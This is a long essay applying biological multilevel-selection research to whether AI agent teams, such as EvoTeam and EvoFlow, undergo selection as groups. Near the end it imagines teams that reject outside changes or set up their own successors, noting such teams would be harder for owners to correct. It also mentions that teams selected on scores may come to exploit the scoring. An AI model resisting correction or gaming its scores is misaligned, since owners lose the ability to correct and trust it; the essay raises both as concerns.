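In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many separate populations. Each started with 16 adults and bred for 37 days, and then Wade counted the beetles. In one treatment he founded the next populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. The 16 founders of a new population always came from a single parent population, so genetic differences between populations carried over. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, populations averaged 178 beetles in the treatment that selected the largest populations and 20 in the one that selected the smallest.

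When Wade propagated control populations without choosing among them, they shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection inside each population favoured traits, probably including cannibalism, that helped individual beetles but reduced the total. Even the populations selected for large size ended up slightly smaller than the original ones, so selection between groups mainly held off a decline.

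Hens in shared cages can peck one another to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) tried to breed hens that could live together without trimming. Each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and Muir either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the drop by the third. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that increase came from longer survival, since hens that lived 348 days at the old laying rate would have produced about 181 eggs.

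Muir also kept an unselected line in single cages, where the hens could not peck each other. Its mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1%, so the selected hens in shared cages were surviving about as well as unselected hens kept alone. This control cannot rule out that conditions in the shared cages improved over the years. A comparison with breeding from the best individual hens is better evidence that selecting families mattered. That method made survival worse in the same starting population, as Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recount in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. A hen may lay well partly by harming her cage mates, in which case choosing the best layers also chooses aggressive birds.

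The quail experiment in that paper tested how much the make-up of a group matters. Muir and colleagues bred two lines for weight at 43 days and counted any bird that died earlier as weighing zero. They chose the breeding birds with the same statistical method in both lines and varied only which birds shared a cage. All 16 birds in a cage had the same father in one line, while no two did in the other. Over about 18 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the cages of relatives and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, too little to distinguish from zero. Mortality in the later rounds was 6.6% in the cages of relatives and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

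The method judged each bird partly by its relatives' weights. If an aggressive family shared a cage, its members injured one another, the family's weights fell and the breeders did not select it. In mixed cages, aggressive birds injured birds from other families, so their aggression did not count against their own family.

Muir and colleagues used only partial group selection in this experiment. On a scale from 0 (individual selection) to 1 (full group selection), their method scored about 0.23 in the cages of relatives. They calculated that full group selection would have produced a somewhat faster response. But it would also have taken all the breeding birds from a few families. The resulting inbreeding would have used up variation that later generations needed. Companies that all copy one winning team face a similar trade-off.

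Group selection can also fail. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* describes selection on the size of fish populations. The heritability of population size was low and possibly negative, so larger parent populations did not reliably produce larger successors. The paper suggests that selection through group extinction may work only if populations are very small or migration is low.

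It is hard to know how often such experiments succeed. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) found 280 studies, 180 of them in laboratories, that measured selection at more than one level. It counted a study as support even when selection between individuals was the stronger force, and it left out 166 papers that offered group selection only as a possible explanation. The 280 studies therefore show that researchers have measured selection at several levels in many kinds of organism, but they don't provide a success rate. The reviewers also acknowledge that some studies that found no group effect probably went unpublished, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026).

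### Why microbial communities are harder to breed

To breed a community of microbes, an experimenter fills many containers with mixtures of species and lets them grow. *Steering ecological-evolutionary dynamics to improve artificial selection of microbial communities* calls the fresh mixtures "Newborns" and the grown ones "Adults". The experimenter scores the Adults on something their members do together, such as breaking down a pollutant, and starts the next Newborns from samples of the best. This approach has produced soil communities that support more plant growth, and *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* reports that it also improved the breakdown of pollutants.

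The main difficulty is that a winning group may not pass on the mix of members that made it win. As *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* explains, several generations of cells can pass during a single round, and different strains multiply at different rates. Suppose half the cells in a winning flask break down the pollutant, and the other half divide once more per round because they don't spend energy on it. A new flask started from this mixture will end the round with only a third of its cells breaking down the pollutant, and the next flask started from that one will end with a fifth.

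AI teams can avoid this loss more easily, because an owner can save the configuration that took the test and copy that version later.

New variation is another problem for breeders of microbes. Trying different combinations of species improves a community only until the experimenter finds a good combination. Some functions reduce the fitness of the microbes that perform them. According to *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, improving such a function further requires mutants that contribute more and lose more fitness as a result, and selection within the community works against those mutants. The paper concludes that community selection is challenging but feasible, and that success depends on details such as the number of communities, their starting size and the length of a round. A commentary on the paper, *Artificially selecting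 microbial communities*, adds that natural communities contain far more species than the two in the simulations.

Microbes also adapt to laboratory conditions whether or not anyone chooses among the containers. Many experiments therefore include control lines in which the experimenter picks the parents at random or makes no choice. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* counts selection as successful only if the trait changes more than it does in these controls.

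An experiment with a single species of alga shows why the control matters. The title of *Adaptive laboratory evolution enhances cell yield and lipid production of Chlorella sorokiniana under mildly cold conditions* reports an improvement, but after 12 transfers the lines under random selection had changed about as much as the others. Each comparison involved only 16 lines, so a modest effect could have been missed. But without the random lines, someone might have credited the choice of parents with a change that happened anyway.

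### Uniform and mixed teams of robots

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, separated two decisions that Muir's hen experiment had combined: whether to make the members of a group alike, and whether to score individual members or whole groups. They simulated small wheeled robots that pushed tokens into a target zone. Each robot had a 256-bit genome that set the connections in a simple neural network. The ten robots in a uniform team shared one genome, while those in a mixed team had ten different ones.

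Under individual selection, robots with higher personal scores were more likely to become parents, while under team selection a robot's chance depended on its team's total score. Random mutations in new genomes added variation. Waibel and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each task, and each run had 100 teams and lasted 300 generations.

| Task | Who earns points | Most successful combination |
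|---|---|---|
| Six small tokens, which one robot can move | The robot that delivers the token | Mixed teams with individual selection |
| Four large tokens, which need at least two robots | Every robot in the team | Uniform teams, with either kind of selection |
| Six small and four large tokens | As above for each kind of token | Uniform teams, with either kind of selection |

Mixed teams did best on the small tokens because they tested more genomes. A hundred mixed teams contain 1,000 genomes, while a hundred uniform teams contain only 100. When the researchers equalized the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome, mixed teams with individual selection did only about as well as uniform ones.

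Uniform teams did better with large tokens, where their best scores were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. This was partly because every robot got a point for a large token, even if it had done nothing, so individual selection couldn't favour the robots that helped. But uniform teams kept their lead after the researchers equalised the number of genomes and gave points only to the robots that moved the token. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it must coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a robot in a uniform team works only with copies of itself.

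When both kinds of token were present, a robot could gain by leaving the large ones to its teammates. It earned points for itself by collecting small tokens and still got a full share of the points for the large tokens its teammates moved. Mixed teams under individual selection therefore evolved to collect mostly small tokens. In another test, the researchers first rewarded only the robots that moved a large token, and mixed teams learned to cooperate. At generation 300, the researchers began giving the points to every robot on the team. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, and the teams' total scores had fallen.

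Uniform teams avoided this problem under either kind of selection. Every member of a team has the same genome, so all the genetic variation lies between teams. A robot that outscores its teammates therefore cannot spread its genes at their expense, and choosing a successful robot is the same as choosing its team's genome.

Mixed teams with team selection never did best, and they did worst of all on the small tokens. The way new teams were formed could explain this, so the results don't necessarily show that selecting whole teams works badly when the members differ. For every new robot, the program picked two successful teams and took a random member of each as a parent. A new team of ten could therefore draw on ten or more parent teams, much like a team founded from a mixed pool, and it did not inherit the combination of robots that had earned the high score.

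Copying an AI team's whole configuration keeps its combination of agents together, and Waibel and colleagues did not test anything equivalent. They also left out tasks that reward specialisation, although specialisation is a common reason to give AI agents different roles. Their results support uniform teams for cooperative work that needs no specialists, but do not show how well selection would work on intact teams such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer.

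### EvoTeam's library of teams

*EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that maintains a library of teams. Each team has a description of the work it suits, a roster of agents and a set of rules for passing information between them. The rosters draw on one pool of agents, so an agent can belong to several teams and bring its skills to each. The rules stay with the team that learned them. The mixing rate between teams is therefore zero for rules but can be high for skills.

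When a task arrives, a language model searches the library for a team whose description fits. If there isn't one, another model forms a provisional team from the pool of agents and gives it no rules. A chair then recruits the agents that the task needs and divides the work among them. Afterwards, models review the record of the work at three levels. They can change the team's roster, its rules or an agent's skills, and they decide whether a provisional team should join the library. For example, one team began with a code-restructuring task, then handled three more coding tasks and gained an agent.

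The researchers trained the system on 116 tasks from four benchmarks in a shuffled order, then froze it and tested it on 838 others. It averaged 59.6 out of 100, compared with 55.6 for Meta-Team, which revises a single team. When the systems trained on each kind of task separately, the first averaged 58.9 and Meta-Team 58.3. So keeping separate teams seems to help mainly when a system has to learn from different kinds of work.

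One case shows how a single team can lose what it has learned. After Meta-Team failed a task that involved emailing students, its review replaced 45 notes about one agent with a single new note. It did the same with 43 notes about a second agent and 31 about a third. Some of the lost notes were about unrelated work, such as checking code. EvoTeam completed the same task and added one rule to the team that did it, leaving 198 rules in six other teams unchanged. The researchers chose this example, so it may not be typical.

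The differences between EvoTeam's teams affect results. Removing the learned rules lowered scores by 10 points on GAIA's general research questions and by about 9 on LOCA-Bench, a set of office tasks. Removing the separate teams as well lowered scores by another 6 points on GAIA and 2.5 on LOCA-Bench. The effects were smaller on coding tasks, and removing the rules slightly raised the score on one set of them.

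These advantages also persisted when the base model changed. Teams that developed on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 77 on GAIA when they ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 78 for teams that had developed on GPT-5.6-Luna itself. In the opposite direction, the scores were 76 and 80. Teams that had not learned scored 72 on the GPT model and 58 on DeepSeek. A copy of an EvoTeam team could therefore keep much of its advantage after a vendor retired the original model, at least between these two models.

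EvoTeam's teams thus vary, and their rules could be passed on and would help a successor, but the teams don't compete or reproduce. Benchmarks score the tasks, but no step ranks the teams by those scores or copies one team to found another. A new team starts without rules even if an older team has some that would be useful. The review can add a team to the library or change a team's roster, but its published instructions include no option to retire a team. A successful team gets more of the work that suits it, much as a company might call on its tax specialists whenever it has a tax question.

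### Other systems that keep the best design

Automated design systems differ in what they preserve. According to Cao and colleagues, Skill-MAS designs all its teams from one set of guidelines, which it revises with what it learns. EMAS tests proposed changes to a team's prompts and structure before accepting them. AgentSquare searches among designs for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, and uses training tasks to select the one it keeps.

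AgentSquare comes closer to selecting whole configurations. When trained separately for each benchmark in the EvoTeam experiments, it averaged 47.7, slightly above a single agent that had not learned (47.1) and below a fixed team (52.1). Meta-Team and EvoTeam, which both learn by revision, scored above 58. This is weak evidence against selection, because the systems also differed in their starting designs and in what they could change.

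*EvoFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) maintains a population of whole workflows, each of which specifies how several language-model calls work together. The system chooses parent workflows, combines and alters them to make new ones, and uses a selection rule that favours good results while keeping the population varied. It therefore selects among designs for teamwork, but because a new workflow can combine parts from different parents, it may lose an arrangement that worked only as a whole.

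| System | Do teams vary? | What do scores or reviews decide? | What does a successor inherit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTeam | Yes, in rosters and rules | Whether to admit or revise a team | A revised team keeps most of its rules; a new team starts with none |
| Meta-Team | No, there is one team per run | How to revise the team | Whatever the revision leaves in place |
| AGORA | No, there is one team per run | Whether to undo a revision | The accepted configuration |
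| Group-Evolving Agents | It has no lasting teams | Which single agents become parents | A parent's code and lessons from a shared pool |
| EvoFlow | Yes, in the design of whole workflows | Which workflows reproduce and remain | Parts of the parent workflows |

### How to tell selection from revision

Revision can make a team much better without selection between teams. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, express the process as a simple rule. An agent or team with configuration A does some work. An update step studies the record and proposes a changed configuration, Ã. The next configuration is then

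A′ = Ã if the change is accepted, and A′ = A otherwise.

Suppose a team succeeds on 60% of its tasks, and an accepted revision raises this to 66%. If we count one team before the revision and one after, there is no variance between teams, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. The entire gain of 6 percentage points is counted as change between the team and its successor.

The calculation changes if the company tests the old version, at 60%, alongside the new one, at 66%, and keeps the better one. Adding the new version raises the average by 3 points, to 63%, and dropping the old one raises it by another 3. Accepting or rejecting a revision can therefore be a small case of selection, in a population made up of one parent and its offspring. AGORA does something like this when it tests a revised team and undoes changes that make it clearly worse. EvoTeam's procedure doesn't compare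 the old and revised versions of a team.

A reviser can learn from one failure, especially in programming, where error messages and test results often point to the cause. But it has to diagnose the problem correctly. Zhou and colleagues warn that a change adopted early may rest on incomplete evidence. Selection needs several teams and reasonably accurate scores, but nobody has to understand why the best team won. Muir's method could reduce deaths among hens without anyone identifying the genes for pecking. Selecting whole teams of AI agents might similarly preserve a useful mix that a reviewer would have broken up.

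Systems may well use both, so an experiment would have to measure what selection adds. Researchers could adapt the microbiologists' random control. They would start two identical sets of varied teams and let every team revise itself as usual. After each round, they would replace the lowest-scoring teams in one set with copies of the highest-scoring ones. In the other set, they would replace the same number of teams but choose at random which to remove and which to copy. If the first set improved more, the difference would be due to selection between teams.

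Such an experiment would need many repetitions, because a few lucky copies could determine the outcome in either set. It would also need long tests, because scores on short tests mostly reflect luck when results vary between runs as much as they did in AGORA.

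## Does it matter that developers supply the differences?

In the flour beetle experiment, Wade kept the populations apart and chose which would found the next ones. Developers and customers do much the same for teams of AI agents. They decide where one team ends and another begins, write most of what makes a team distinctive, and make the copies. A critic could therefore argue as follows:

1. A collective individual needs its own capacity to undergo selection against others of its kind.
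2. Agent teams get their boundaries, their differences and their copies from developers and customers.
3. Agent teams therefore lack a capacity of their own for selection.

Developers largely do supply the differences between agent teams. Teams in AGORA and Meta-Team rewrite their own rules, but people decided that those teams would exist and what they could change. The argument therefore depends on whether a capacity can be a team's own if outsiders maintain it.

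### Must the mechanisms be internal?

Clarke defines a demarcation mechanism by its effect, so a wall that somebody else built could qualify. In a footnote to *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, Clarke stays neutral on whether individuals must have such mechanisms "within their own skins". Mechanisms in the environment may be enough, especially early in a transition to a new kind of individual, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable.

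This view is appealing partly because it helps avoid a circular explanation. If organisms need a germ line before selection can act between them, selection between organisms cannot have produced the germ line. Clarke's example of sticky cells avoids this problem because chance alone starts the clumping, and selection between clumps can then favour sturdier ones. A boundary in the environment could start the same process.

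In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, Bourrat (2022) agrees that external mechanisms can start a transition but argues that they must become internal before the group is a true individual. Bourrat distinguishes three cases according to the source of a group's variation, fitness differences and heredity.

| Bourrat's term | Source of the three properties | Possible example among AI agents |
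|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Darwinian | An observer's choice of how to group things | All agents whose names begin with A |
| Darwinian-like | Mechanisms outside the group | A team that a vendor's access controls keep separate and a customer copies |
| Darwinian | Mechanisms inside the group, which help it withstand disturbance | A team that screens outside notes and sets up its own successors |

One of Bourrat's reasons is that external mechanisms may produce only cross-level by-products. Suppose deer form herds solely because grass grows in scattered patches. Faster herds escape predators more often and leave more offspring, but the speed of the individual deer fully explains this. But Bourrat concedes that these herds have no policing mechanism, so Clarke's definition already excludes them.

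The other reason is that a small change in the environment can dissolve a group whose boundaries are all external. Agent teams do have this weakness, since a vendor could merge their memory stores tomorrow. But this affects how long selection between teams can continue, and selection can still act on them until then. Externally supplied differences are enough if we want to know which kinds of team will become common, though on Bourrat's view they don't make a team an individual in its own right.

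### Cells on separate patches

In 2020, Andrew Black, Bourrat and Paul Rainey published a model in which the environment does all the work of setting up selection between groups. They called this ecological scaffolding. The model goes through a repeating cycle:

1. A single cell settles on each patch, and every patch has the same amount of food.
2. The cells divide and use up the food. They also die, after one unit of time on average. If a cell's division rate is b when food is plentiful, the population grows at a rate of b × (share of food left) − 1. It therefore peaks when the share left is 1/b, and then it shrinks. Occasional mutations change b.
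3. No cell can move to another patch until a fixed time, T.
4. At time T, something such as wind or water carries cells to a fresh set of patches. One cell founds each new patch, drawn at random from all the living cells. A patch with many living cells is therefore likely to found many new patches, and a patch whose cells have all died founds none.

Fast-growing cells always outcompete slow ones on the same patch. Which patches leave more successors depends on T. For a patch with a million units of food, the model's equations give roughly these numbers of living cells:

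| Division rate of the founding cell | At time 10 | At time 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3,000 | 350 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 28,000 |

At time 10, the faster cells outnumber the slower ones by about 20 to 1. By time 30, the faster cells have run short of food and mostly died, and the slower cells outnumber them by about 80 to 1. When the researchers set T to 30 in simulations that began with a division rate of 1.8, the cells evolved to divide more slowly, although faster mutants kept becoming more common within patches. When the researchers set T to 10, the division rate rose to the maximum the simulation allowed.

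The model can also produce a trait that makes little sense for a single cell. In one version, some divisions produced sterile cells that used food and could never found a patch, but helped other cells on their patch disperse. With T at 30, the chance that a division produced a sterile cell rose from near zero to about 15%. Sterile cells disappeared when they gave no such help.

These groups of cells have no membrane around them and cannot copy themselves. Selection between patches still changed the cells' traits, so selection between groups is possible even when their boundaries and copying come from outside.

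### From patches to customer accounts

Deployment has a counterpart for each part of the model.

| In the model | In deployment |
|---|---|
| Patch | A customer's account, or one project within it |
| Food | The money and work the customer gives the team |
| Growth on the patch | The sessions, notes and edits that build up between reviews |
| Time until dispersal | The time until the customer reviews the team |
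| Dispersal | Copying the configuration to another account |
| Death of the patch's population | Cancelling the project |

If the comparison holds, how often a company reviews its teams could affect which ones spread. Weekly reviews may favour teams that close tasks quickly, while a company that waits a year has time to notice that some of the quick work needed expensive repairs.

But the comparison fails in two ways. Cells run out of food because of their own behaviour, whereas a customer may cancel a good team because the customer's company has gone bankrupt, which adds chance to the outcome. Also, nothing moves between patches before dispersal, but a new base model, a changed default or a public skill can reach thousands of accounts on the same day.

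The most serious mismatch with the model arises when a new team copies parts from many teams. The model's cells also come from a common pool, but each new patch receives only one cell, so it has a single parent patch. An engineer may instead take a prompt from one team, skills from five others and an orchestrator from a vendor. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) points out that we can't talk about fitness or heritability without knowing which organism is whose parent. If each new team averages some trait over six unrelated source teams, the variance between new teams is one sixth of the variance between their sources, much as in teams drawn from a mixed pool. Good parts can still spread this way, but there is little variation between whole teams for selection to act on.

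Copying one complete configuration fits the model much better. It also has an advantage over dispersal by single cells, because it can preserve a combination of different agents.

### When the external structure goes

*Endogenization* happens when groups come to maintain for themselves the properties that an outside structure first gave them. It does not occur in the 2020 model. If cells in it could move freely between patches, fast growers would soon take over and the group traits would disappear.

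In a 2022 simulation, Bourrat added a link between growth and movement. Fast-growing cells tend to leave their patch, while slow-growing ones stay and make it harder for newcomers to settle, perhaps by producing a glue that takes resources to make. At intervals, if the cells in a patch grow slowly enough, one of them can leave to found a new patch. Bourrat ran the simulation for 30,000 cell generations on a grid of 200 patches, with growth rates from 0 to 2.

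- When cells could always move between patches, the average growth rate rose to nearly 2.
- When a barrier stopped all movement except the founding of new patches, the growth rate usually fell below 0.3.
- When Bourrat removed the barrier after 1,500 generations, the outcome depended on the conditions. The growth rate stayed below 0.5 if patches were small and could found new ones often. Otherwise it tended to climb back toward 2.

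In the cases that lasted, a slightly faster-growing cell gained little from its freedom to move, because it exhausted its patch before its descendants could leave. This does not fully explain how groups become independent, because Bourrat built the link between slow growth and staying put into the model and allowed only small mutations. A single large mutation to fast growth would destroy the groups.

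*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) shows more precisely when a group trait can persist. In its model, a particle, such as a cell or a self-copying molecule, uses a unit of its patch's resources and then either copies itself or leaves to found a new patch. If particles copy themselves with a fixed probability, each patch size has one best probability. The population evolves toward the new best value when the patch size changes and returns to the old value when the old size returns, so the evolved trait does not persist.

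The result can differ if particles respond to their neighbours. Suppose a lone particle copies itself with probability θ, and a particle with neighbours does so with probability 1 − θ. At θ = 0.5, neighbours make no difference. At θ = 1, a lone particle always copies itself and a particle with neighbours always leaves. A patch with R units of resources then sends out R/2 particles, the most it can.

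In patches of 100 units, the population has two stable states, at θ of about 0.41 and at θ = 1, with a low point in fitness between them at about 0.66. In patches of 20 units, only θ = 1 is stable. A population at 0.41 therefore cannot reach full coordination while it stays in large patches. If the researchers move it to small patches for long enough, it passes 0.66 and keeps its coordination after they restore the large patches. If they restore the large patches too soon, the population may fall back to 0.41. Physicists and biologists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*.

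Small patches may not be needed everywhere. When Doulcier and colleagues simulated patches ranging from 2 to 100 units, coordination evolved only in those with fewer than about 39. It then spread back into the richest patches and displaced the original type. By analogy, a few industries with strict isolation rules might produce ways of working that later compete successfully in more open markets.

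These results show that a group trait can outlast the conditions that produced it. They are weaker evidence that groups can do without external boundaries, because Doulcier and colleagues restored the old patch size but never removed the patches. The most coordinated groups also had only one or two particles at a time, and the effect tended to disappear in much larger groups.

### What would count as endogenization in agent teams?

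The mechanisms that keep a team distinct would have to be part of the team and keep working after outsiders stopped maintaining them. Suppose a vendor stops separating different teams' memory stores. A team might still reject outside notes that conflict with its own tested rules. If a copy of the team inherited this habit, its configuration would be keeping the team distinct, as the vendor's access controls once did.

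It shouldn't matter that a person first wrote the rule, because Bourrat's distinction concerns where a mechanism operates. For example, a customer may create a file that locks the versions of a team's skills, but the file is copied with the configuration and protects every copy from unplanned changes. This is only a partial example, because a person or tool outside the team may still have to enforce the lock.

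Today an engineer usually copies a team by choosing its configuration and installing it elsewhere, but a team with permission to open new projects could set up a successor itself from its own prompts, skills and notes. The third thing to look for is internal policing, such as a rule that stops one agent from filling the team with copies of itself.

Researchers could test for endogenization by running two sets of similar teams for several months, one with isolated memory and one with shared memory, and copying the most successful isolated teams along the way. They would then give every team the same memory store and skill library. If the isolated teams became as alike as the others within a few weeks, their differences had depended on the external boundary. If the differences lasted, affected success and passed to new copies, the teams would be maintaining at least part of the boundary themselves.

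*Individuality Through Ecology* describes an extension of the patch model in which cells modify their environment, and the modified environment later serves as the ecological scaffold. Agents that wrote the access rules for a shared folder would do something similar. They would still depend on a vendor for their model and on someone to pay for computing. But Bourrat thinks it would be too strict to demand resilience to every disturbance, since even human cells can revert to living more independently when they become cancerous.

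Owners may have good reason to prevent all this, because a team that kept rejecting outside changes after its owner wanted it to accept them would be harder to correct.

### Is it only breeding?

When people choose which teams to copy, they are still selecting on heritable differences, even if some object that this is breeding and does not belong with natural selection. Breeding can work even when the experimenter supplies everything at the level of the group.

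*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put a roughly equal mixture, which looks yellow, into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each well they kept, and used each sample to start a new well. The green bacteria grew faster, so selection within each well worked against the mixture. Mixed communities still survived in the lines selected for colour, whereas in a control where the researchers picked wells at random, every well was entirely green after 35 rounds.

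Being yellow did not benefit the bacteria, and they had not evolved a way to keep the mixture balanced. Plastic wells kept the communities apart, and the researchers chose which ones reproduced. Selection between communities still overcame selection within them, and the random control rules out the transfers themselves as the cause.

Rainey also accepts copying by people as a form of inheritance, and imagines a society that requires parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to new devices for their children. Each person and device could then evolve as a pair, although the device cannot reproduce by itself. This thought experiment is about pairs and isn't evidence about agent teams, but it relies on the same kind of outside help.

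The results of breeding do depend on the breeder. A company may favour fast teams in spring and low-cost ones in autumn. If it stops choosing, selection within teams and changes from outside may undo its work. Rainey expects the same of human groups if a government separated them by law and let them split when they met a target. They would undergo artificial selection as long as the government enforced the rules. Rainey sees almost no chance that the groups would continue without enforcement, because individuals would gain by breaking burdensome rules.

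### Design with foresight

Design raises a harder problem than breeding. A breeder chooses among the animals available, whereas an engineer can predict that a change will help and make it to every team at once. If the engineer is right, every team improves without any selection between teams.

Some change in agent teams certainly comes from design, and in the Price equation it counts as part of the difference between a team and its successor. But design and selection can work together. Suppose ten teams each succeed on 60% of their tasks. Engineers give five of them a new planning rule and the other five a new reviewer, expecting both changes to help. The planning rule raises success to 66%, and the reviewer lowers it to 58%. The average is now 62%, so design has added 2 points. If the companies with the reviewer then replace their teams with copies of the teams with the planning rule, the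 average rises to 66%, and selection has added 4 points.

Selection could act on differences between these teams because the engineers were partly wrong. With perfect foresight, they would have given every team the planning rule and left no differences to select. In practice, foresight is far from perfect. In *SkillsBench*, for example, the most comprehensive skills barely helped, and many of the skills that agents wrote for themselves did harm.

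Foresight can also reduce variation when engineers share beliefs. If they have all read the same guide, they will tend to make the same edit, whereas random mutations are not biased toward a popular solution. So engineers supply variation by design only when they disagree, work on different problems or make different mistakes.

To credit selection with an improvement, one would have to separate the gains engineers made by editing configurations from the gains that came from copying some configurations more than others. Showing that a successful team has many copies isn't enough. Companies that keep version histories could separate the two kinds of gain if they also record which team each copy came from.

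### Which features of a team should count?

Clarke's definition is flexible because it depends only on effects. A wall, a contract or a rule in a prompt can each be a demarcation mechanism if it keeps teams distinct. Sterner (2015) argues in *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality* that this flexibility makes the definition hard to use.

It can be hard to decide what belongs to the group. Sterner imagines a clump of identical cells that passes on a parasite. If we count the parasite as a member, the group contains plenty of variation and seems less of an individual. If we count it as part of the environment, the clump is nearly uniform. We cannot settle this by asking which side the parasite is on if our definition allows mechanisms to be either inside or outside the group. The same question arises when ten agent teams send their code to one shared reviewing agent.

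The problem grows when different mechanisms mark out different groups. A bank might write separate prompts for each of 30 teams but give them all one memory store and pay a single bill. It then has 30 units if we count by prompts, but only one if we count by memory or billing. Sterner thinks mechanisms deserve special weight if they make others apply to the same set of members, so a rule that each team must have its own prompt, memory and budget would be important. Clarke's two categories have no place for such effects of one mechanism on another.

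Sterner also distinguishes the capacity for selection from the capacity for adaptation. For example, cheats may spread as cooperation becomes more common, so that selection continues without the group getting better at what it does. Similarly, a company could spend years copying teams based on their scores and end up with teams that exploit the scoring.

Godfrey-Smith's alternative combines effects with specific physical features. A minimal Darwinian individual belongs to a population that meets the basic conditions for selection, and a paradigm case belongs to one that can also build up complex adaptations. For groups, Godfrey-Smith looks for a bottleneck, a germ line and integration among the parts. The table applies these features to agent teams, along with three more criteria that Sterner lists.

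| Feature of a paradigm case | How agent teams compare |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Fairly close when a new team starts from one saved configuration, less so if it also inherits a large, varied memory |
| Germ line | Fairly close, since anything a session does not save is lost to later copies |
| Integration | Low for identical workers on separate tasks, higher for a planner, programmer and reviewer who need each other |
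| Success depends on the team's own character | Often weak, because price, a customer's data and a vendor's decisions also matter |
| Small changes have small effects on fitness | Uncertain, since El Kandoussi's two-line prompt greatly changed how agents behaved |
| One team's success comes at another's expense | True when a company replaces a team, but not when it opens an extra account |

Agent teams fit the paradigm best in how they can be copied and worst in how much their success depends on outside circumstances. Godfrey-Smith also uses the term "scaffolded reproducers" for things that other machinery copies. (The term is unrelated to an agent's scaffold.) A host cell's machinery copies viruses, for example, yet selection clearly acts on them.

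Sterner finds Godfrey-Smith's approach more useful in practice, because biologists can look for a bottleneck or a germ line more easily than they can measure a capacity for selection. But Godfrey-Smith's approach doesn't explain why those three features are the ones that matter. Some philosophers of biology argue that biofilms, which are layers of bacteria that often contain several species, are fairly good individuals even though they lack a genetic bottleneck. Sterner therefore recommends keeping both approaches.

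Some things also count as individuals without any capacity for selection. A biologist counting the animals in a field would include a mule, even though it is sterile. Similarly, a company can hold one team responsible for a faulty program even if it never copies that team.
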